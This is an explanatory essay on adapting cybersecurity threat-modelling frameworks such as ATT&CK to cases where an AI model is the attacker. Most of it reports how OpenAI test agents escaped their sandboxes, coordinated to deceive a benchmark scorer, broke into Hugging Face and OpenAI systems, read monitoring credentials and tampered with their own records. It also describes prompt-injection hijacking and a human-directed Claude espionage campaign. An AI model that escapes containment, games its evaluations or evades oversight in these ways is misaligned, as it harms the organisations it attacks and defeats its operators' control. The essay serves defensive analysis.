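# Extending cybersecurity threat-modelling frameworks to treat the AI model itself as the adversary

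## Threat modelling, and what changes when the model is the attacker

In threat modelling, the people who build or run a computer system work out how someone might attack it. They produce a threat model, which is a structured account of who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and how they might proceed. Teams use it to decide which weaknesses to fix first and what to watch for afterwards. The attacker in a threat model is called the threat actor and can be a person, group or system, but has nearly always been human, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

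An AI agent is an AI model run in software that lets it use tools, execute code and take many steps towards a goal. The organisation that runs it, its operator, usually has to give it accounts, passwords and access to internal files before it can do anything useful. If the model had aims its operator would reject, it would already have access that an outside attacker has to work to gain. Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries addressed the problem in joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). NCSC-NZ, the New Zealand agency among the six, says the guidance covers both threats to agents and risks from the agents' own behaviour. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* quotes the agencies' warning that governance mechanisms made for people "do not always translate effectively to autonomous AI agents".

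### The four questions

Most threat modelling follows four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do well enough? According to Tufts University, Adam Shostack first set them out in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. Fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, later made them the core of the Threat Modeling Manifesto. The questions aren't specific to one kind of attacker, so they still apply when the attacker is an AI model, but the answers change.

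A team draws the system to settle what it is working on. According to a University of Wisconsin teaching text, the drawing should include users, active components, data and trust boundaries, which are the lines where something less trusted meets something more trusted. An organisation's own AI model would ordinarily sit inside the boundary with the rest of its software. A team that treats the model as the adversary has to draw a new boundary around it and check everything that crosses: every file the model requests, every command it runs and every message it passes to another instance (a second running copy, with its own task and limited memory).

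Most of the tools below help to answer the question "What can go wrong?" In conventional software, a component does harm because it has a bug or because somebody has subverted it. With an AI agent, the team must also consider that the component may select a harmful action on its own while working as built.

Some remedies carry over with little change. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, observes that organisations already restrict their agents through least privilege, which gives each component only the permissions its task requires, and zero-trust design, which doesn't treat a request as safe merely because it comes from inside the network.

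It is harder to establish whether the team did well enough with an AI model than with ordinary software. Infosecurity Magazine notes that generative AI gives different outputs from one trial to the next, so a test provides statistical assurance, whereas an older kind of fix could close a hole permanently. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, add that supervision gets harder as the system's abilities exceed the supervisor's. They therefore plan to use AI to help oversee AI, which means the team must also show that the overseeing model can be trusted.

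### Attack trees, STRIDE, ATLAS and ATT&CK

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the root and the steps that could lead there on the branches (Grofsky, 2025). STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised in 1999, is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. ATLAS, maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a catalogue of the ways adversaries attack AI systems (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*).

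ATT&CK is MITRE's older and larger catalogue, and it covers attacks on computer networks in general. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, place it at a middle level of detail. STRIDE and similar schemes describe broad processes and goals but give little detail about individual actions or how one leads to another. Databases of software flaws are detailed but don't indicate when an attacker would use a given flaw. ATT&CK connects these two levels by sorting actions by purpose.

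The sorting has several layers. A tactic is an intermediate aim of the attacker, the "why" of an action. A technique is a particular way of achieving a tactic, and many techniques divide further into sub-techniques. Under the tactic of Persistence, for example, stands a technique called Pre-OS Boot, in which the attacker arranges for code to run before the operating system loads; its sub-techniques differ in where that code sits. At the bottom are procedures, the records of how a named group or piece of malware actually carried a technique out. MITRE lists fifteen tactics for enterprise networks, in this order:

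| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the target before acting |
| Resource Development | Assemble what the operation will need, such as servers, accounts and tools |
| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run hostile code on the victim's machines |
| Persistence | Keep access through restarts, resets and attempts at removal |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain permissions beyond those already held |
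| Stealth | Make hostile activity pass for normal use |
| Defense Impairment | Damage security tools so that defenders cannot see events or cannot trust what they see |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn the layout of the systems from the inside |
| Lateral Movement | Go from one machine to others |
| Collection | Gather the data that serves the goal |
| Command and Control | Communicate with captured machines in order to direct them |
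| Exfiltration | Move data out of the victim's systems |
| Impact | Alter, disrupt or destroy systems and data |

The order of the tactics roughly follows the course of an intrusion, though an attacker may skip stages or return to them, and one technique can serve several tactics. Actions are classified by their purpose, so an analyst needs some idea of what the attacker was after before classifying one. Strom and colleagues give the example of an intruder who deletes files, which counts as evasion of defences if the aim is to avoid detection, but as Impact if the aim is to destroy data for its own sake.

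MITRE has revised ATT&CK since publishing it in May 2015 with 9 tactics and 96 techniques. Version 20, the current one, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). The number of tactics rose from 14 to 15 only in April 2026, when version 19 split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used version 18 for its 2026 study of attackers' use of AI, and so worked with 14 tactics. MITRE can also add a tactic to cover a new kind of attacker goal, as it did in 2019 with Impact. Until then the catalogue had dealt mainly with the theft of information, and no existing tactic described the goals of ransomware and disk-wiping attacks.

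MITRE draws the entries in ATT&CK largely from publicly reported incidents, along with some offensive research into methods that attackers are likely to adopt. Strom and colleagues defend this policy as a way to keep out theoretical techniques that defenders are unlikely to encounter. It has served defenders well against human groups with long records, but it is a handicap when the threat actor is an AI model, because the public record of such incidents is short and a catalogue of past attacks leaves out techniques that no attacker has used yet.

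Two other features of ATT&CK fit an AI agent awkwardly. Its stated focus is on external adversaries, who start outside the network and must get in. It also relies on context to distinguish hostile from ordinary use of a legitimate account. Strom and colleagues advise defenders to log account activity but say that account use alone would rarely justify an alert. An agent routinely uses its own legitimate account, and it may take harmful actions through the same account as useful ones.

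### Four roles for an AI model in an attack

"AI attack" can refer to four situations with different threat actors, and a threat model that runs them together will protect the wrong thing.

An AI model can be the target of an attack. In data poisoning, an outsider tampers with the data a model learns from so that the finished model misbehaves in ways the outsider chose. In extraction, someone with limited access to a model reconstructs it. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes both attacks.

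A human attacker can also use a model as a tool. In September 2025 a group that MITRE describes as probably linked to China used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government bodies. The agent did most of the work, from scanning networks to sorting stolen data, with little human involvement. In its entry, MITRE still names the human group as the adversary and lists access to Claude Code as a capability the group obtained, much as it lists the group's scanning software.

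The third role is the hijacked agent, which an outsider takes over by planting instructions in material the agent reads. Zenity Labs, a security research team, contributed an example to ATLAS involving Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. When an employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details, the attacker's planted text causes it to return fraudulent ones. The attacker doesn't need a stolen account, because Copilot already has the necessary access.

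Finally, a model can be the attacker without anyone directing it to do harm. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses a small case that ABC News reported on 10 August 2026. A user's AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. In a case with far higher stakes, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Only the model's role as an attacker in its own right is the subject here.

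Which cases count as the model being the attacker depends on whose definitions one adopts. Shah and colleagues sort risks by which party has bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, while a mistake has no adversary. They count a harm as misalignment when the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and they define "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias left over from training. The gym assistant is hard to classify on this test because the public account does not establish whether it had reason to think the removal was unwelcome. NIST separates the risks of hostile input and tampered models from the risk that a model harms security without any adversarial input, for instance by following the letter of its instructions in a way nobody wanted. This distinction is easier to apply, and therefore better for threat modelling, because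 an investigator can look for hostile input in the logs but has to infer what a model knew.

A model and a person can also attack together. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, that recruits a malicious person to help move its weights out of the company. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it. Defending against this attack requires safeguards against both a hostile user and a hostile model.

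### Access, goals and tactics

Analysts must specify three things before they can say what a model might do as an attacker. The same three things also let analysts compare threat models built with quite different tools.

Access comes first, and includes the model's accounts and permissions, the machines on which it can run code, its connections to the internet and to other instances, and whether it can reach its own weights or the systems that monitor it. The operator granted this access and can, in principle, list it, whereas an analyst has to estimate the access of a human intruder.

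Goals are much less certain. Investigators infer a human group's aims from its history, its choice of victims and what it does with the proceeds. There is little such evidence for a model, so the analyst has to assume a goal. A modest assumption is that the model wants only to finish its assigned task and will use forbidden means to do so. A more extreme one is that it has a lasting aim of its own, such as staying in operation against its operator's wishes. A threat model that doesn't state the goal is difficult to check, because almost any action is useful for some goal.

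The model's access and goal together determine which tactics it would need. The six agencies' guidance gives the example, quoted by ITPro, of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. If the operator has given this agent administrator rights, it does not need Initial Access, Credential Access or Privilege Escalation, the stages at which defenders hope to catch an intruder. It only needs to switch off the updates, and the closest tactic is Defense Impairment. But MITRE defines that tactic by its goal, which is to reduce defenders' ability to detect and respond to an adversary. The agent has no such goal, although its action leaves the system just as exposed.

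The list of tactics grows if we assume a different goal. An agent with the same rights that was trying to survive being replaced would need Persistence and probably Stealth. It would also need Exfiltration if it meant to run elsewhere. The software is the same in both examples, so a statement that a given model "could" carry out some tactic means little unless it specifies the model's access and goal.

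### A planning assumption

Treating a model as the adversary means assuming, for planning purposes, that it pursues aims its operator would reject. Security teams can assume this without believing that the model is hostile or has anything like human malice. They already plan this way for other threats. ATT&CK grew out of exercises at MITRE that followed an "assume breach" rule, in which defenders assumed an intruder had already got in and practised finding one. The rule let them test what the remaining defences would catch if the outer ones failed.

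Shah and colleagues give the same reasoning for AI. Their first line of defence is to train a model that does not have misaligned goals. The second treats the model as an untrusted insider and uses access control and monitoring to limit the harm if the training has failed. This second line would be worthless if it assumed that the training had worked. They also argue that developers must prepare for the most severe harms before there is clear evidence of the danger. The six agencies ask organisations to make a weaker assumption, that agents "may behave unexpectedly", and to favour deployments that they can contain and reverse (the passage is reproduced by ASIS International, an association of security professionals). An operator can make this assumption without taking a view on the model's aims.

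A team that assumes the model is an adversary may look only for scheming and overlook mistakes, such as an agent breaking something because it lacked a piece of information. The Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against such exaggerated attention to adversaries. Shah and colleagues leave these mistakes to ordinary safety engineering, because testing and staged deployment should work about as well for AI errors as for human ones. That division is reasonable as long as somebody does the ordinary engineering. If a threat model shows that an agent could disable its own monitoring, the team has reason to close that path, but the result is not evidence that the agent would take it, because the analysis assumed hostile intent from the start.

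## OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it. ATT&CK describes most of what they did inside Hugging Face's network quite well, but it is much less useful for explaining why they were there or how hundreds of them worked together.

The attack is unusually well documented. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and a technical timeline on 27 July. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, is the main source for the agents' reasoning. For it, two researchers from METR,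 a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out that OpenAI dictated the terms of that investigation. The transcripts were also so long that the three researchers had AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Simple counts, such as the number of messages, are therefore more dependable than claims about why the attacking agents acted as they did.

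### What OpenAI gave the agents

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Each agent receives a target program and must use one particular vulnerability to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. The agents all shared one service, Artifactory, a repository from which they could install software.

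METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an unreleased research model and about 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at long tasks and work with other agents. It had also turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because it wanted the evaluation to measure what the models could do without them. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often the public products would behave this way.

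Many of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and find the board.

A list made before these tests of the access OpenAI had granted would have included a sandbox and a software repository, but probably not an internet connection or a way for agents to talk to each other. Artifactory turned out to provide both.

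### The lead-up, May to early July

Agents had been misusing Artifactory for two months. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a data file left a note in the repository asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, and around that time a team at OpenAI noticed the notes and the internet access.

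Some of these agents were not taking hacking tests. One that tried to break through Artifactory on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet and could not open the files it needed. In Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities and motivations of AI agents, finds cheating on such ordinary tasks more concerning than cheating confined to hacking exercises. He thinks it suggests that the misbehaviour has deeper causes.

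On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the alert to the evaluation and the improvised message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory and caused an outage. OpenAI then rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

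According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the outage did not realise how significant the communication between agents was. The company now says agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Its responders had a category for an unauthorised administrator account and dealt with the account, but they had none for agents pooling their work.

### From the message board to Hugging Face

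Agents found a new way onto the internet on 8 July. Late that evening one of them, having concluded that its task was impossible, posted a request for help in a part of Artifactory that other agents could read. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

The next morning an agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work. Most of its assignments were about deceiving the benchmark's automated scorer. Hugging Face hosted records of other AI systems' attempts at similar tests, and agents started looking for a way to read them.

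On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to disclose internal files. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack, and about 700 took part in total. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% took part. That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and in under 13 hours the agents had administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of servers managed as one system.

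Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. The rest carried on until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. By then the agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was benchmark solutions in five datasets.

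skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's own count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. These include the agents' work on a sandbox at Modal, a cloud computing provider, which they had taken over from one of its customers and used as a launchpad. They were inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure for about two and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day, and 7,677 of the actions fell on 11 July alone.

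### OpenAI's own computers

The agents remained active at OpenAI after losing access to Hugging Face. On 13 July, agents had stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' credentials. METR's investigation did not cover what happened next, so the account of it comes only from OpenAI.

On 19 July, agents in one evaluation gained full control of a machine that ran Artifactory and moved to connected systems. In a separate run the same day, agents based on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The intrusion ended with agents in control of a research cluster. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and made changes that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data.

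OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July in response to an alert. At first there was no sign of a link to the breach at Hugging Face, although OpenAI had asked the company, as a customer, on 17 July whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach, and the companies realised that the incidents were connected.

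### What the agents were after

iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* notes that the reported motive changed over the summer. On 21 July, OpenAI said its models had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. Hugging Face reached a similar view from its logs, concluding that the intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" (quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

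The transcripts show that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But under the instructions, only the intended vulnerability would count, and some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They wanted to know how this check worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag they already had.

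METR had its AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. The labels could overlap, and 97 agents showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The analysts judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to separate. Hugging Face's reading was therefore incomplete but not wrong, and a victim could hardly have inferred more from an intruder's actions alone.

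The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Of the few that held back, one declined to take part and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering, the manipulation of a person to gain access. Such misgivings rarely changed what the agents did, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human. The agents did not seem intent on causing damage, however. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

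This is misalignment as Shah and colleagues define it, because the agents knowingly acted against their developer's intent. It also fits NIST's category of harm without adversarial input, because no outsider planted instructions. But many agents acted on requests from other agents, so an investigator who read only one agent's log might think that agent had been hijacked.

### The attack in ATT&CK's terms

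Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, has mapped the intrusion onto six ATT&CK tactics. The details below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Tactic | What the agents achieved at Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Initial Access | Got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets |
| Execution | Ran their own commands on 41 production servers |
| Privilege Escalation | Gained full control of at least one production machine and administrator-equivalent access to one cluster |
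| Credential Access | Took credentials for cloud services, databases, source code and internal messaging |
| Lateral Movement | Spread from the first server to several clusters and the company's private network |
| Command and Control | Exchanged instructions and results with captured servers through ordinary public web services |

Defenders can describe all of this behaviour in existing terms. Elastic says its existing detection rules cover it. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since a server that suddenly runs unfamiliar programs is suspicious whoever is behind it. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses an AI model to sort security signals, detected the intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were involved.

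ATT&CK also has tactics for several actions that Elastic's six leave out. Taking over the sandbox at Modal was Resource Development, because it gave the agents a base for the attack. Downloading private code was Collection and Exfiltration, and creating administrator accounts in Artifactory was Persistence. Elastic was writing a practical detection guide for its customers, so it didn't need to classify every action.

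The mapping changes if OpenAI is treated as the victim, because the agents needed no Initial Access. OpenAI had started them inside its own environment and, until early July, had given them a shared credential for Artifactory. They used that credential to build the first message board, without exploiting any vulnerability. A defender watching for a break-in would have seen routine file writes from an ordinary account.

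The outage of 4 July is also hard to place. It looks like Impact, but nothing suggests that the agents wanted Artifactory to fail, since they depended on it. An analyst who classified strictly by purpose would leave the most visible harm of the lead-up out of the mapping.

### What no tactic describes

Command and Control covers how an attacker communicates with the machines it has captured, but not how attackers organise among themselves, which the agents did extensively. They divided up the work and developed conventions for claiming a job, pausing others and vetoing a plan. After one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The agent that had taken over the first agent's notes sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, but other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

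METR's analysts identified eleven main coordinators of that attack, all of which had stopped running by early on 12 July. Activity on the board fell sharply, but the remaining agents still copied Hugging Face's source code the next day.

Access could also outlast the agents that gained it. ATT&CK defines persistence as an attacker keeping its own access, but on 19 July one group of agents used key material left behind by another group, from a separate run with a different model. Shutting down the agents that stole the key would not have ended this access, because any later agent that could read the repository could pick up the key.

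Some agents took actions that could crash them or make their own tasks impossible, so that others could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or expected to fail anyway, and argued that these agents had nothing to lose. One agent with plenty of budget hesitated to give up its own chance, then agreed, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another volunteered for a test and never reported back, and the others then warned everyone not to repeat it. ATT&CK records what an action does for the attacker but not what the attacker was willing to lose by taking it. This matters to defenders because a crashed run that looks like a technical fault may have been an experiment.

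Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions.

It is hard to think of a human intruder who would break into a company to learn how a test was scored. Companies usually decide what to protect by asking what a thief or spy would want, and benchmark solutions would rank low on most such lists. ATT&CK covers the theft of these files under Collection, but Hugging Face could not have used it to identify them as a likely target. To do that, the company would have needed to know what task OpenAI's agents were working on.

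### Identifying the adversary

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model was behind it. Elastic lists several habits Hugging Face's responders had noticed that set the intruder apart from a careful human. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, sometimes seconds later, which suggests parallel workers or lost memory. They followed expert moves with malformed or pointless commands and produced large amounts of incoherent text. They took routes that no person would choose, such as using a company's production systems to solve test questions, and they left encryption keys exposed. Their searches also contained terms from the benchmark, which revealed what they were working on.

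Elastic recommends using these signs as context for other alerts and not blocking activity based on them alone. That seems right, because most of them come from weaknesses that a better agent might not have. Benchmark terms will appear only when the agents are taking a benchmark. The repetition may remain a useful sign for longer, since it can result from many agents working in parallel as well as from one agent's mistakes.

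Once OpenAI had come forward, Elastic could also fill in the Diamond Model, which analysts use to describe an intrusion in terms of its adversary, capabilities, infrastructure and victim. Elastic lists OpenAI's models as the adversary and notes that they were running under reduced safeguards. The capabilities are the methods the models used, from entry through the dataset system to command and control. The infrastructure is the public web services and short-lived sandboxes they worked through. Hugging Face is the victim, and Elastic adds OpenAI as a second victim because the agents had exploited OpenAI's systems too.

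MITRE could name a human group as the adversary in the Claude Code campaign, but there was no such group at Hugging Face, so Elastic had to name the AI itself. That choice is sound, but the diamond lists OpenAI only as a victim, even though OpenAI was the operator that chose the models, switched off safeguards and supplied the computers on which the agents ran. A reader who wanted to prevent the next incident would look to the operator first. The single entry for the adversary also doesn't show that there were about 700 attackers, which sometimes interfered with each other.

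### How new was it?

Soon after OpenAI's admission, the SANS Internet Storm Center diary entry *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* urged security practitioners to keep a sense of proportion. It calls the techniques mundane because exposed credentials and unknown vulnerabilities are familiar ways into a company. It sees the attack's speed as new, along with an agent putting the steps together without supervision. It also advises readers to treat OpenAI's story as marketing until somebody corroborates it. The programmer Simon Willison was more impressed, calling the attack "very sophisticated" in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

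Much of the corroboration has since arrived, along with evidence that wasn't available when SANS wrote its entry. METR emphasizes scale and coordination. It judges that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with a very long run. Some experiments were possible only because one agent could take a risk while others watched the result.

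However, the agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer, and METR cannot say how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They could also be clumsy, as when one agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. METR also warns that its AI analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents worked together.

SANS and METR largely judge different things. SANS looks at the techniques, the level at which ATT&CK works, and its verdict on them has held up. Even OpenAI, which calls this the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, writes that such groups "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". METR looks at how the attacker was organised. The SANS view is more useful to a company in Hugging Face's position, since the defences that stop a human intruder would have stopped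 many of the same steps. An operator has more to learn from METR, because the operator can see and interrupt the cooperation that made the attack possible.

Scale does matter to the victim in one way, because many agents can work on different exploits at once. OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or proceeds one step at a time. On 11 July, while some agents used the first malicious dataset to read Hugging Face's files, others developed two more ways to exploit the same processing system, one of which let them run commands. If Hugging Face had closed only the first hole that morning, the agents would still have had another way in by the afternoon.

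## Anthropic maps attacks made with Claude onto ATT&CK

Nobody directed the attack on Hugging Face, but more often a person picks the targets and an AI model does some or most of the hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) mapped a year of such cases onto ATT&CK and found an entry for every action they recorded. But counting those entries did little to identify the most dangerous attackers.

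### A year of banned accounts

The study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarized what each user had done with Claude, extracted the techniques from each summary and matched them to ATT&CK. They recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics ATT&CK had at the time.

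These accounts are not a representative sample of attackers. Anthropic left out other accounts it banned in the same period because it could not reconstruct their activity in enough detail. The sample also excludes attackers Anthropic never caught and those who used only other companies' models. The data cover only what the attackers did with Claude. If an intruder wrote malware with Claude and then moved through the victim's network by hand, the study would show no Lateral Movement.

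Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Claude helped 560 of them (67%) develop malware but helped only 54 (6.5%) with Lateral Movement. Those 54 had the highest risk scores of any such group, nearly 10 points above the average. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of this rise, but they also saw more users of low and moderate skill asking for help inside live networks.

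The number of techniques an attacker uses has become a poor guide to skill. The least skilled users in the study averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026). The median account in the study used 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues suggest might have pointed to a mature and well-funded operation five years ago.

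### A risk score that adds

Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 with three components. Threat, worth up to 35 points, covers how clear the user's intent is, how skilled they are, what intelligence exists about them and how they try to avoid detection. Vulnerability, also worth up to 35, covers how much the model could contribute to the harm and whether the user accessed the model through a tool that can act automatically. Impact, worth up to 30, covers the actual or potential consequences.

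Conventional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, on the reasoning that an attack missing any one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues add the three instead, because they wanted to know which users deserve a defender's attention, including those whose attacks are incomplete. In their example, a novice experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit. Multiplication would give a risk of zero because the novice has no hostile intent, even though a dangerous program now exists.

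Suppose the novice gets 30 points for vulnerability, 20 for impact and none for threat. The sum is 50, slightly above the study's average of 46.8. If we instead express each component as a fraction of its maximum and multiply, we get 0 × 0.86 × 0.67 = 0. The table shows what happens to these invented figures if only the threat component changes.

| Threat points | Sum, out of 100 | Product, out of 1 |
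|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 17.5 | 67.5 | 0.29 |
| 35 | 85 | 0.57 |

The table also helps when nobody can tell what an actor intends, as is usually the case with an AI model. An analyst who knows nothing about the threat component still knows that the sum lies between 50 and 85. The product could be anything from 0 to 0.57, so whether the case mattered would depend on the analyst's guess about intent. Addition therefore suits a team that wants to plan for a hostile model without first establishing that it is hostile.

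But any capable agent with wide access would start with a high score, however well it behaved, and the score would mostly rank agents by ability and access. That is acceptable for deciding which agents to restrict first, but less so for deciding whether an agent's latest action was an attack or a mistake. The score's components also treat the attacker and the model as separate. If the model is the attacker, its ability counts twice, once as the attacker's skill and again as the model's contribution to the harm. Guru and colleagues built the score for human users and warn that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

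### The espionage campaign

One group, which used Claude Code for espionage in September 2025, reached the maximum score of 100. Its campaign used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, comparable to dozens of medium-risk accounts in the study. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group divided the work between its operators and Claude. The operators gave Claude a target, and Claude scanned it, looked for weaknesses and prepared a way to break in. A person had to approve the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

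The attackers told the model that the work was defensive security testing, so it did not need a hostile aim of its own. Because it worked from their machine and had to break into the victims' systems, the campaign passed through nearly every tactic in ATT&CK. An organisation's own agent would already have access to its organisation's systems.

Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. The group used mostly open-source hacking tools and built its own software to connect them to Claude.

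Guru and colleagues attribute the campaign's danger to orchestration, by which they mean that the model carried out one step, looked at the result and chose the next. That description is slightly simplified, because the group's own software tracked progress and moved the attack from phase to phase. Claude broke the work into tasks and made most of the decisions within each phase.

The score of 100 is weak evidence for their explanation, because no component measures orchestration directly. The closest is the part of the vulnerability component that gives points for automated tools, but 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, so that part could hardly have set this group apart. A state-backed group that had broken into government agencies would probably have scored close to the maximum for threat and impact even if people had typed every command. To isolate the effect of orchestration, Anthropic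 would need to compare this group with a similar one that attacked similar victims by hand.

Similar caution applies to the correlation between the number of techniques an account used and its risk score, which was 0.27. Squaring this shows that the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in risk scores. But Anthropic designed the score and doesn't list the number of techniques among its inputs, so a weak correlation is not very surprising. It would be better to compare the number of techniques with an independent measure of harm, such as the number of systems each attacker broke into.

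The campaign still shows that a list of techniques leaves out something important. The same thirty techniques could describe either an amateur asking Claude for one piece of malware after another or a group breaking into several organisations at once.

The lists also depend on who compiles them. MITRE's own entry for the campaign, drawn from Anthropic's public account, contains 26 techniques and sub-techniques. None of them belongs to Lateral Movement, although MITRE's summary mentions lateral movement and Anthropic's researchers recorded two such techniques. An analyst who relied on MITRE's list would miss the tactic that Anthropic found to be the best marker of a dangerous attacker.

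### Does ATT&CK lack an entry?

Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK has no entry for the behaviour that makes these attackers dangerous, such as orchestrating a whole attack autonomously, deciding during it where to go next, and having AI direct the execution without human intervention. They also report that all 13,873 of their observations fitted an existing category.

Both statements can be true because the researchers searched each summary for techniques, so they were unlikely to record behaviour that was not a technique. They also seem not to have recorded the order of events. The total works out at 16.7 observations per account, very close to the median of 16 different techniques, which suggests that they counted each technique once per account, however often the account used it. Data in this form could not show whether attackers used orchestration.

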